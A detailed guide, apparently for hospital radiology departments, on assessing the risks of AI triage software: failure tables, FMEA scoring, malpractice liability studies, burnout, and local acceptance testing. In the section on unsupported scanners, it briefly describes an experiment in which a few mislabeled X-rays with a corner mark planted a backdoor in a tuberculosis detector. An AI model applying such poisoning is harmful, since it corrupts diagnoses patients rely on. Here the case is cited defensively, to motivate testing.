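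**Poor performance in a subgroup.** Brady and colleagues warn that software is more likely to be biased if its training data don't represent the patients it will be used on, and that differences in scanners and protocols can also introduce bias. In a Swedish study included in the mammography review, Transpara missed seven cancers with the cut-off at 5, six of them in women with dense breasts. Seven cases are too few to show that density was the reason, but they are grounds for checking how the software performs in these women.

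Software with high overall sensitivity can still miss many bleeds in a particular group of patients. Suppose that 20 of the 200 bleeds in the invented hospital are in people who have had brain surgery, and that the software finds only 14 of them, a sensitivity of 70%. If it finds 166 of the other 180, its overall sensitivity is still 90%, but the patients with earlier surgery have a tenth of the bleeds and six of the 20 misses.

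**Unsupported scanners and protocols.** Some failures are obvious, such as those Cardoso and colleagues mention, where high-resolution images use up the computer's memory or the software can't handle a scan's geometry. Failures that give no error message are more dangerous. Gadepally and colleagues retrained a tuberculosis detector on fewer than ten normal chest X-rays, each with an unusual mark in the corner and falsely labeled as tuberculosis. The model then diagnosed tuberculosis from the mark alone. The sabotage was deliberate, but it makes it plausible that a new scanner's labels or image processing could change a result without warning.

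**Outages.** The hypothetical hospital does five or six head CTs a day, so a week without the software affects about 38 scans, nearly four of them with bleeds. If the staff know about the outage, patients are no worse off than in a hospital without the software. If the staff don't know, they may take the lack of alerts as a sign that there is no bleed.

**Invented statements in drafted reports.** *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026) lists errors that a reporting system should look for, including claims the images don't support, the wrong side of the body, and mistakes with negation. A draft that loses the word "no" from "no haemorrhage" reads as smoothly as a correct one. Kazemzadeh and Naderi work for a company in this field, and their paper gives no figures on how common the errors are.

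The table shows how the invented department might record these failures. Each failure is rated by its worst plausible harm, using the four-step severity scale (minor, major, critical, fatal) in van Vroonhoven's example chart.

| Failure | Severity | How often | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed bleed | Fatal | 20 a year | Read every scan within an hour |
| False alarm | Major if staff treat it as a diagnosis | 180 a year | No treatment on an alert alone |
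| Urgent scan pushed down | Fatal | Unknown | Maximum wait for every scan |
| Wrong patient | Fatal | Unknown | Match the name, number and order before showing a result |
| Weak subgroup | Fatal | 6 of the 20 misses | Switch the product off for that group |
| Unsupported scan | Fatal | Unknown | Block scans outside the stated settings |
| Outage | Fatal if nobody notices | About one bleed every two days of outage | Show "not analysed" instead of a blank |
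| Invented statement in a draft | Fatal | Unknown | Radiologist reads the images before opening the draft |

Nearly every row says "fatal", so severity alone won't tell the department where to start.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Many hospitals rank risks using failure mode and effects analysis, which came to healthcare from the aerospace and car industries. A team from several professions maps the process step by step and lists how each step could fail. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000, and the team addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

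In *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024) applied the method to an imaging process in which AI looks for tumours and doctors interpret its output. A hardware failure scored only 5, because it is rare and obvious. An unreliable model scored 3 for frequency, 8 for severity and 10 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 240, the highest number in the analysis. They assumed the 10, which means that people would notice the error at most 20% of the time, because they knew nothing about the model's reliability. The first round of scoring ignores checks already in place, and the team scores the process again after adding controls. If a second doctor's review brought the detection score down to 5, for example, the product would halve to 120. A hospital has to test whether a second doctor would catch that many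 errors.

The main objection to multiplying the scores is that they are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) illustrates the problem with numbers like those below. The radiology examples are invented.

| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
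|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm delays another patient's report | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 |
| Patient with a missed bleed goes home | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |

The two failures tie, although few people would call them equally serious. If the team raises both severity ratings by one point, the delayed report scores 256 and the missed bleed only 216, so the department would deal with the delay first. The calculation for the 2,000 head CTs doesn't have this problem, because P1 and P2 are real proportions.

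The lists can also be incomplete. Two teams analysed what could go wrong in their hospitals' use of two antibiotics, and Shebl and colleagues compared the results with 22 incidents in the hospitals' own database. Nine incidents were of kinds that neither team had listed, including seven missed doses. The teams may have overlooked other kinds too, because incident databases capture only a small share of errors. A radiology team could similarly overlook scans that never reach the software. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could suggest failures that experts had missed in radiotherapy planning.

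Defenders of the method usually reply that the scores are only a rough guide and that its value is in getting people from different jobs to work through a process together. Shebl and colleagues accept the second point. Some users, however, take the scores more literally. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* uses the product of the scores as the basis for an "objective comparison across risks".

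Another reply is to stop multiplying the scores. The car industry now has a table that assigns a high, medium or low priority to each of the 1,000 combinations of scores, giving most weight to severity, then to frequency, then to detection. *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy* (Kornek and Bert, 2024) compared this table with the multiplied score in a simulation of 10,000 failures. The table called for an average of 1.7 corrective actions per failure, and the multiplied score for 3.6. These averages show how much work each method demands, but not how many patients it protects. The paper also proposes an adjustable version that adds weighted scores, but adding ranks is open to the same objection as multiplying them.

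It seems sensible for a radiology department to use real counts where they exist, and scores only for failures that nobody has counted. The department should never ignore a failure that could kill someone just because its scores multiply to a low number.

### The harm of going without the product

Radiologists working alone also miss findings. In the Norwegian mammography study, Transpara flagged 92 of the 205 interval cancers, all in women whose screening result had been negative. *AI safety net catches missed liver tumors* (Yesil, 2026) reports that AI used as a routine backstop caught dozens of liver lesions that radiologists had overlooked, and that doctors changed patients' care as a result. *Real-World Study* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that radiologists detected brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, better when they worked with an algorithm. In an evaluation of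 Aidoc's First Read on more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray images, radiologists who used its draft reports made significantly fewer major errors (Yesil, 2026, *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors*).

Finding more disease doesn't always prevent harm. Many small aneurysms, for example, never burst, and operating on them is risky. But a department that counts only the errors AI introduces will overstate the case against using AI.

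Without the software, all 200 patients with bleeds in the hypothetical hospital would wait in the ordinary queue. If delay matters for one in ten, 20 a year are at risk. With the software, two are at risk, assuming radiologists read the flagged scans in time. Those two would have waited anyway, so the software fails to help them but doesn't injure them.

The software causes harm if it makes things worse for the patients it misses. If false alarms delay the queue enough to raise P2 from 10% to 12%, another 0.4 patients a year are at risk. If night staff send people home because there was no alert, P2 might rise to 50%, which would put ten of the 20 missed patients at risk. That is half the number at risk without the software, but eight of the ten would have been safe without it.

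The one-hour rule changes this comparison too.

| Patients at risk each year | No time limit | Every scan read within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 20 | 2 |
| With the software | 2 | 0.2 |

On these assumptions, the one-hour rule alone protects as many patients as the software alone. Adding the software to a department with no time limit spares 18 patients a year from a dangerous delay. In a department that already reads every head CT within an hour, the software spares fewer than two and still raises 180 false alarms.

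## Rate the risks to radiologists and hospitals

When a missed bleed injures a patient, the patient or the family may sue. They usually have to prove negligence: that a doctor owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage.

A radiologist who reads a patient's scan owes that patient reasonable care, so the duty to the woman who fell at home is easy to establish. Missing her bleed is a breach only if a competent radiologist would have found it in the same circumstances, and careful radiologists do miss some bleeds. If she would have died even with immediate surgery, the miss didn't cause her death. If she recovers fully despite the delay, there is little damage to claim for.

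In a malpractice claim, AI mainly affects whether the radiologist is found to have breached the duty of care. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) that courts used to rely heavily on customary practice and now look more at what a competent doctor would do with the knowledge and resources available. An AI alert is one of those resources. A radiologist could look careless for dismissing an alert, or for acting on one from a product that is usually wrong.

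### Whom a patient can sue

The radiologist is the obvious target of a malpractice claim. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases over 30 years. Diagnostic errors accounted for 71.3% of radiology claims, compared with 27.6% in other specialties, and payments in radiology cases averaged $344,197 between 2010 and 2025.

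A hospital can be liable for its staff's mistakes (vicarious liability) and for its own. Hospitals have a duty to check that their doctors are competent, and the Milbank Memorial Fund, a US health policy foundation, suggests that courts could extend this duty to new AI systems. Poor training, maintenance or updates could also make a hospital liable. Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute for AI research, describes a lawsuit alleging that an Atlanta hospital harmed patients by failing to update a surgical microscope's software. The plaintiffs could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice because the software handled administrative functions. A radiology department that lets its triage software fall several versions behind might face a similar claim, even if its radiologists did nothing wrong.

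Patients may also sue the manufacturer over a defective product. In the United States, most decisions so far suggest that software doesn't count as a "product", but the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *LS&HC Horizons 2023*, considers the question far from settled. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. A patient would still have to connect the defect to the injury. The review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that this is difficult when nobody can explain how the software reached its result.

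The United States and Europe also differ in who decides whether there was a breach. In a US trial, a lay jury usually decides after hearing experts hired by each side. In Germany, judges take a more active role and routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles the question. Radiologists in the US therefore have to worry about how a decision will look to members of the public, while those in Germany have to worry about how it will look to another doctor. Procedures vary elsewhere in Europe.

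No court appears to have decided a radiology AI case yet. Experts told Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, that there are few precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability in fields like radiology. One of the closest is the Supreme Court of Alabama's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), in which a dead man's estate sued two doctors and the companies behind a heart screening program whose output the doctors had followed. According to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), the developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A radiology vendor can put the same term in its contract.

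In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems when clinical AI harms patients. It also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, contract terms that make one party cover another's legal losses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In November the AMA called for laws to protect doctors who use a product as intended, and to make hospitals responsible for harmful errors by products they require doctors to use. These are proposals, so a department that buys software now has to plan under existing law.

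### What mock jurors made of a missed finding

With so few court decisions, most of the evidence on how AI affects blame comes from experiments. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, mostly at Brown University, published one in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. Participants read a short description of a lawsuit against a radiologist. For 652 people, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, and for 682 others, a lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient, from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

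| What participants learned about the AI | Missed bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It missed the finding too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It missed the finding too, and is wrong in 1% of the scans it leaves unflagged | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It flagged the finding | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It flagged the finding, and half its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Overriding an AI alert made the radiologist harder to defend in both cases. The increase for the bleed was 16.6 percentage points, but with about 130 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be between about 5 and 28 points. When the AI had also missed the finding, the result was close to that with no AI.

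Disclosing the AI's error rates helped the radiologist a great deal in the bleed case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein attributes this to people's tendency to think of AI as magic and to become more sympathetic to the radiologist once they know AI makes mistakes. The evidence is weaker in the cancer case, where the drops of about six and seven points are small enough to be due to chance.

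The two disclosed rates are almost the same as those of the invented triage product at 10% prevalence. At 2% prevalence, about 84% of the product's alarms would be false, and telling jurors this might help a radiologist's defence even more. In a hospital where 52% of scans show bleeds, only about 9% would be false, and telling jurors this might hurt the defence. These effects on jurors are speculation, because the experiment tested only one value of each rate. Even so, a hospital should know the figures for its own patients before a lawyer asks for them.

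The same team published a second experiment in *Nature Health* in 2026, using the same hypothetical bleed. This time the AI always flagged the scan and the radiologist always reported no bleed. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of the mock jurors found the radiologist at fault if the radiologist had looked at the images only once, after the AI's alert, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the alert.

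These figures fit well with the first experiment, where 72.9% sided with the patient after an overridden alert and 56.3% when there was no AI. The participants were different, so the comparison is loose, but a second look seems to have removed most of the extra blame. AJMC (2026), the website of *The American Journal of Managed Care*, notes that it's unclear whether a second look would also help when the AI misses the finding.

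Triage software complicates this workflow because a radiologist who sees a head CT at the top of the list can guess that the software flagged it. The department could hide the alert, but then urgent scans would lose their priority. It is easier to let the radiologist see the alert and require another look at the scan before anyone dismisses the alert. The *Nature Health* experiment didn't test that arrangement, so the 53% figure may not apply.

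### When doctors judge other doctors

Tacconelli and colleagues tested whether AI affects blame in the same way when doctors assign it. Their trial repeats a 2021 US experiment, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, and adds German participants. The final analysis included 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians from four academic hospitals. The physicians answered as if they were court-appointed experts.

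Each participant read about Ella, an ovarian cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonably careful practitioner could have made the same decision.

When the AI recommended standard care, all three groups rated the doctor who accepted the advice as more reasonable than the one who rejected it. The average ratings were 5.45 for accepting and 4.74 for rejecting among US adults, 5.24 and 4.73 among German adults, and 6.03 and 5.31 among the physicians. When the AI recommended non-standard care, the two doctors got similar ratings.

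"Similar" is used fairly loosely here. Two groups counted as equivalent in the trial if they differed by less than half a standard deviation, and all three gaps for standard care were also smaller than that. Among the German physicians, the data on non-standard care are compatible with a gap of up to 0.75 points in favour of accepting the AI's advice, slightly more than the gap they showed for standard care. A larger sample of physicians might well reveal a preference.

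Even the doctor who rejected standard care got an average rating above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants leaned, on average, towards thinking that a careful practitioner could have made that decision too. The result is also hard to apply to radiology, because a faint bright patch on a CT scan has no standard reading, unlike a drug, which has a standard dose that a doctor can look up. The trial suggests that doctors who act as court experts also give weight to AI advice, but it doesn't show how much an overridden bleed alert would matter for a German radiologist.

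### From a vignette to a real claim

The 75% figure is not a radiologist's chance of losing a case. The mock jurors read a short account and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses, may see the scan itself, and argue with one another before they decide. Real jurors also have to consider causation and damage, while the radiology experiments asked only about the duty of care.

According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, most radiology malpractice lawsuits never reach trial. The experiments may still be relevant to those cases, since lawyers consider what a jury would do when they negotiate a settlement. If both sides expect an overridden alert to look bad to a jury, the patient's lawyer can probably ask for a larger settlement.

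A bigger problem is that jurors' opinions don't show which way of working is safer for patients. A radiologist could avoid overriding a correct alert by agreeing with every alert. In the invented hospital with 2,000 head CTs a year, 180 patients would then have further scans or treatment for bleeds they don't have. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about this kind of defensive medicine. Agreeing with every alert might not protect the radiologist either, because a patient can also sue if a doctor wrongly stops their blood thinner and they then have a stroke. Both radiology vignettes involved missed disease, so they don't show how jurors would react to such a case.

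Second looks are easier to justify. Suppose, using invented figures, that radiologists in the hypothetical hospital dismiss all 180 false alarms and, by mistake, 2% of the 180 true ones. They dismiss about 184 alerts a year, three or four of which are real bleeds. At three minutes each, second looks at all of them take about nine hours, or $2,700 at an assumed $300 an hour. If a successful claim costs the average payment of $344,197, the second looks would pay for themselves if they prevented one such claim every 127 years. This calculation leaves out the effect on patients who wait while a radiologist looks again, and the more important benefit of catching any missed bleeds in time.

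### False alarms and stored marks

Dismissing 180 false alarms the first time takes another nine hours a year. That is modest for one product, but ten similar products would take a department 90 hours, more than two working weeks. Some radiologists also explain in the report why they disagree with the AI. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) warns that this can slow them down and cause resentment.

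AI might save enough time elsewhere to make up for this, but the evidence is mixed. Parikh and Lexa describe a systematic review of 48 studies of AI and efficiency in medical imaging. About two-thirds of the studies that measured time reported a saving, but the reviewers found no significant effect when they pooled the comparable studies. More than half of the 48 studies had a declared or potential conflict of interest.

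A patient's lawyer can already use a log of dismissed alarms to support a claim. Some hospitals also store the AI's marks permanently with the images, so if the radiologist signs a report of no haemorrhage and the patient turns out to have had one, the lawyer has an image showing where it was. The radiologist may remember a good reason for dismissing the mark, but a jury would probably find a reason written at the time more convincing. One sentence is enough, for example "The AI alert corresponds to a calcification, unchanged since 2023."

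A report is harder to defend when the AI result arrives after the radiologist has signed it. If the software takes 20 minutes and the radiologist signs after 10, the archive will contain an alert that nobody considered. A lawyer reading the file two years later could conclude that the radiologist ignored the alert. The hospital can prevent this by messaging the radiologist whenever a late result contradicts a signed report, as long as someone is on duty to answer.

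Deleting the marks is probably worse than keeping them. The vendor may have its own copy, and a hospital that destroys records may appear to be hiding something. The department should decide before launch which outputs it keeps and for how long, and apply the same rule to every patient.

### Burnout and loss of skill

Vendors often promise that AI will reduce burnout. Parikh and Lexa found two studies that measured this directly, both from China, with opposite results. In a national survey of 6,726 radiologists, 40.9% of those who used AI had burnout, compared with 38.6% of those who didn't, and heavier users had more burnout. In the other study, of 68 public hospitals, radiologists who had used AI for longer reported less burnout.

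Both studies surveyed people at a single point in time, so neither can show that AI caused the difference. Overworked departments may be quicker to buy AI, for instance, and radiologists who dislike it may stop using it. The gap of 2.3 percentage points is also small. A department will probably learn more by surveying its own staff before the launch and again six months later.

AI could also make radiologists' work more tiring, because if software takes over the normal examinations, they spend the whole day on difficult ones. Parikh and Lexa add that radiologists need to read many normal scans to remember what normal anatomy looks like, and need such scans to teach trainees. Radiologists might also earn less in practices that pay by volume without allowing for complexity.

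Radiologists who rely on AI may get worse at reading images without it, or never learn to do so. Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists with AI experience at hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich. Seven brought up automation bias or dependence on AI, mostly as a future problem. Two feared that trainees would not develop their own judgement, and one of them compared it to learning to drive only in automatic cars. Another radiologist, by contrast, expected that trying to catch the software's mistakes would keep them more alert.

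These are opinions from a small group, and they don't show that anyone's skill has declined. Still, a loss of skill would be most dangerous during an outage, when radiologists have to work without the software. A simple precaution is to have trainees write down their own findings on non-urgent scans before they open the AI's output.

### Responsibility without control

Radiologists may also take the blame for things they can't control. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University argue in a *JAMA Health Forum* article, quoted by Bettelheim, that people believe the human operator controls the technology, so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". The researchers report that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

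Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible for harm involving AI. In a survey of 675 members of the European Society of Radiology, described by Parikh and Lexa, 41% expected the radiologist to take responsibility and 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

How much control a radiologist has depends on the task. A radiologist reading a head CT with an alert on the screen can look at the images and overrule the alert. But if triage software fails to flag a bleed and the scan waits three hours, the radiologist who eventually opens it did not choose its place in the list. The AMA raises a related concern that doctors may have no way to check the inputs when software recommends treatment from incomplete or outdated records (Bettelheim).

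A hospital can also take control away from radiologists by giving them too little time. If it asks a radiologist to approve 200 AI-drafted normal reports an hour, each one gets 18 seconds, barely enough to read the text, let alone check the images. The radiologist's name is on every report, so the hospital can blame the radiologist for errors that such a quick review is unlikely to catch. If the hospital wants radiologists to take responsibility for the reports, it has to give them enough time to examine the images and the authority to overrule the software.

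### A provider risk register

The invented hospital's register might look like this. The hours come from the earlier assumptions, and "unknown" means that the department should start counting.

| Risk | How often | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A radiologist dismisses a correct alert | 3 or 4 a year | Second look, with the reason in the report | About 9 hours a year, plus the writing |
| False alarms interrupt other work | 180 a year | One named radiologist per shift takes the alerts | That person reads fewer other scans |
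| A late AI result contradicts a signed report | Unknown | Automatic message to the radiologist on duty | Software work, and more interruptions |
| Burnout gets worse | Unknown | Staff survey before launch and after six months; drop the product if it adds to the strain | Staff time, and perhaps a cancellation fee |
| Trainees come to depend on the AI | Unknown | Trainees record their own findings first on non-urgent scans | Slower reading and teaching sessions |
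| Radiologists answer for results they can't check | Every examination, if time is too short | A minimum reading time and written authority to overrule the software | Fewer examinations an hour |
| The contract leaves the hospital to pay for the vendor's errors | Every claim that the clause covers | A lawyer and the hospital's insurer review it before purchase | Legal fees, and possibly a higher price |

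## Test the product on local examinations before use

Neither risk register is much use until the department knows how often the product errs on the department's patients. It can find out through local acceptance testing, which checks the product on the site's own examinations against criteria set in advance. This takes months of work, so a department may be tempted to rely on published figures instead.

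### Why published accuracy may not carry over

*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three bleed detectors on 3,902 emergency head CTs from a Stockholm hospital. All three had FDA clearance and European certification, and ran on the manufacturers' default settings. Two manufacturers asked to remain anonymous. The first row of the table gives the average for commercial products in a 2025 meta-analysis, *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*.

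| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Average of earlier studies | 89.9% | 95.1% |
| Product A in Stockholm | 61.4% | 97.2% |
| Product B in Stockholm | 63.6% | 97.5% |
| Aidoc in Stockholm | 90.3% | 99.0% |
| First radiologist in Stockholm | 86.4% | 99.4% |

A hospital that bought product A or B based on the average would have expected it to miss one bleed in ten, but it would have missed more than one in three. Stricter cut-offs might explain part of the shortfall, because both products also raised fewer false alarms than the average, but they don't explain why Aidoc's product did better than both on the same scans. Most of product A's false marks (85 of 110) were on or near the falx, a normal fold of membrane between the two halves of the brain, which nobody could have predicted from a published specificity.

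Products do sometimes match their published figures in practice. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* (2025) reports a sensitivity of 88.8% and a specificity of 92.1% for one bleed detector in injured patients. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) covers three products over more than 15 months of routine use in one city. All three found at least 93% of bleeds, but one had a specificity of about 75%, compared with 91% and 92% for the others. Each product analysed a different set of scans, which may explain some of the gap. These products differed mainly in false alarms, unlike those in Stockholm, which differed mainly in misses.

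Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, argue that an algorithm's accuracy depends on the hospital using it. Scanners, slice thickness, technologists' habits and the mix of patients all affect it. They compare local test results to an antibiogram, a hospital's table of which antibiotics work against its own bacteria. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* mentions a lung nodule detector approved in Japan whose false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient depending on the make of scanner.

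### Form a governance group

In May 2026 the council of the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved a practice parameter for imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). SIIM (2026) calls it the first comprehensive "operating manual" for using AI in clinical work. According to the ACR (2026), the parameter advises practices to set up a governance group, keep an inventory of their AI tools, test each tool locally before deployment, and monitor it afterwards.

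In the more detailed text that went to the council, the ACR wants the group to include at least one imaging physician who is able to lead it, alongside people from areas such as IT, medical physics, administration and law. Members should be impartial, so a radiologist who asks for a product should stay out of the decision on it, and the manufacturer should not take part in the discussion. The group keeps minutes of its decisions, the risks it has accepted, and the conditions under which it would withdraw the product.

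A small department can start with fewer people. Awais and Rehman suggest a radiologist, someone from IT, a medical physicist, a quality and safety lead, and a contact at the vendor. The vendor's contact can answer technical questions without helping to decide whether the product passes.

The practice parameter isn't law, and the ACR states that its parameters do not set a legal standard of care. Lawyers could still cite them in a malpractice case. Iowa's Supreme Court declined in 2013 to treat an earlier ACR standard as a national rule, but a judge in an Arizona appeal wrote that such guidelines can help establish what care a doctor owed. Local testing may also become a condition of accreditation. The ACR already requires it for its voluntary recognition programme, and AuntMinnie reports that the ACR's council could approve a formal accreditation programme in spring 2027.

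### Write the pass and fail criteria

The group should agree on its criteria before anyone runs the product. "At least 95% sensitivity" is an incomplete criterion because a product can pass a small test by luck. For example, a product that misses one bleed in ten on average has a 12% chance of finding all of the first 20.

If a product misses a share *p* of diseased cases, its chance of finding all *n* cases in a test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. This is the upper 95% limit on the miss rate, because if the true rate were higher, a test with no misses would happen less than 5% of the time. Showing a sensitivity of at least 95% requires a limit of 5% or lower, so the product must find all of about 60 diseased cases.

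At 10% prevalence, a department would need about 600 head CTs to find 60 bleeds, or three to four months' work in the invented hospital that does 2,000 a year. At a prevalence of 0.76%, close to the rate of cancer in the Norwegian mammography study, finding 60 positive cases would take about 7,900 examinations. These are averages, and 600 scans could easily contain only 50 bleeds, so the department should keep collecting scans until it has enough bleeds rather than stop at a fixed number.

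The test is also strict, since even a product with a true sensitivity of 99% has a 45% chance of missing at least one bleed in 60. One miss raises the number of bleeds needed from about 60 to 93, and two raise it to 124. This strictness makes sense for rule-out, where no radiologist would catch a miss. A department can reasonably accept more misses in triage, where a radiologist reads every scan.

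The invented hospital might set these criteria for its triage product, using 1,000 scans with 100 bleeds.

| Measure | To pass |
|---|---|
| Missed bleeds | No more than 13 of 100 |
| False alarms | No more than 108 of 900 |
| Scans the software fails to process | No more than 10 of 1,000 |
| Time from scan to result | Under five minutes for 950 of 1,000 |

The limit of 13 comes from the same kind of calculation. A product that misses 20% of bleeds would have less than a 5% chance of missing 13 or fewer in the test, so a pass is good evidence that sensitivity is above 80%. A product with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass this part of the test about 88% of the time. Products A and B, at their Stockholm sensitivities, would almost certainly fail.

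Choosing criteria after seeing the results defeats the purpose of having them. Suppose the product misses 16 bleeds and fails. Someone points out that five of them were tiny and wouldn't have changed the patients' treatment. Without those five, the product misses 11 of 95 and passes. The argument about tiny bleeds may be correct, but the group should have made it before the test, when nobody knew how it would affect the result.

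A similar problem arises when a department tunes a product and measures its accuracy on the same cases. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) describe how seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester set up software that can detect 124 kinds of finding on chest X-rays. The trusts had to choose which findings would move an X-ray up the reading list. Some of the authors work for the software's suppliers.

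| Findings that trigger priority | Known cancers flagged | Share of all referred X-rays moved up |
|---|---|---|
| 18, chosen by their statistical link with cancer | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 41, all those of possible clinical importance | 97.3% | 37.9% |
| 32, chosen by clinicians with the data in view | 95.9% | 21.6% |

The clinicians' list is a sensible compromise. Its results may look slightly too good because the clinicians tested it on the same X-rays they used to draw it up, but with 1,282 cancers the effect is probably small. A hospital that adjusts a cut-off until the software finds all 60 of its bleeds could badly overestimate how well the software will perform, and should test the new cut-off on fresh cases.

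### Assemble local cases

The ACR recommends testing on local images from a range of scanners, models and protocols, of good and bad quality, including low-dose scans where the department uses them. Testing only clean images is a common mistake. The Stockholm study, for example, left out patients with brain tumours and anyone who had had a head CT in the previous two months. Those exclusions make the products easier to compare, but a department that will use the software on such patients has to include them in its test. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* recommends adding difficult cases, such as images with severe streaks from metal implants.

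Small hospitals have trouble collecting enough positive cases. If a hospital does 500 head CTs a year and 5% show a bleed, it will have 25 positive cases a year and need more than two years to collect 60. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) notes that community hospitals also lack the money and physics support that academic centres have for local testing.

The cheapest solution is an enriched sample, for which the hospital searches several years of its archive for 60 or more bleeds and adds a few hundred scans without one. This is enough to estimate sensitivity and specificity. But bleeds are more common in the sample than in practice, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be, so the hospital has to recalculate the positive predictive value for its own prevalence. The ACR's AI Central website has a calculator that predicts a product's errors this way, according to the ACR's *CMS Finalizes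 Practice Expense Methodology Change*.

Searching an archive for an enriched sample mostly finds disease that somebody reported. The Manchester team excluded lung cancers if the original report described no abnormality. The software's sensitivity of 95.9% therefore applies to cancers that radiologists had already noticed, and it may do worse on those they overlooked. Old scans may also come from a scanner that the hospital has since replaced.

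Hospitals can also pool their results, provided they test the same version with the same settings. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes software packages that run on each hospital's archive, so no patient data leave the building. But pooling can hide a problem at one site. If five hospitals contribute 12 bleeds each and the product finds all 60, the combined upper limit on the miss rate is about 5%, but each hospital's own limit is still 22%. Once the product is in use, a registry such as the ACR's Assess-AI can also compare a hospital's results with those of other sites.

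### Set the reference standard

To count the product's errors, the department needs a reference standard, which is its best available answer on whether each patient had a bleed. The existing radiology reports can serve as this standard at no cost, but they contain the radiologists' own errors.

In the Stockholm data, the first radiologist missed 24 of the 176 confirmed bleeds, and Aidoc's product flagged 17 of those 24. If the team had treated the first radiologist's report as the truth, those 17 correct alarms would have counted as false, making the software look worse than it is. The seven bleeds that both the radiologist and the software missed would have counted as correct negatives, making it look better than it is.

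Järlevi and colleagues also had a second radiologist's report for every scan. They re-examined all 385 scans that either radiologist or any of the three products had called positive or uncertain, and a neuroradiologist settled the doubtful ones. This is a good method for hospitals to copy because it reserves expert time for disputed scans. The person re-examining the scans should not know what the software found. Tombach and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewer knew, which may have biased the result.

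The other 3,517 scans, which every radiologist and product had called negative, got no further review. A hospital could have an expert re-read a random sample of such scans, but a small sample would leave considerable uncertainty. If the expert re-read 300 and found no bleeds, then by the 3/*n* rule up to 1% of the 3,517 might still contain one, or about 35 scans. In that worst case, Aidoc's sensitivity would fall from 90% to 75%. The true number is probably much lower, since two radiologists and three products would all have had to miss the same bleed. Later scans and hospital records can help find any patients whose bleeds were missed.

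### Run the product silently

Silent testing, also called shadow mode, means running the product on live examinations without showing the results to the clinicians treating the patients. Before starting, the department should check that the installation works. The PACS-AI team supplies ten benchmark examinations with each model so a hospital can confirm that it gets the same outputs as the developers.

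A silent run can reveal problems that a test on archived scans can't, such as scans that arrive with missing slices or the wrong label, a network that slows down in the evening, or examinations that the software may skip. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* warns that live behaviour can differ sharply from results on old scans. Only two of the models in the platform's registry had completed a deployment on live examinations, and most were still being integrated or tested on old scans.

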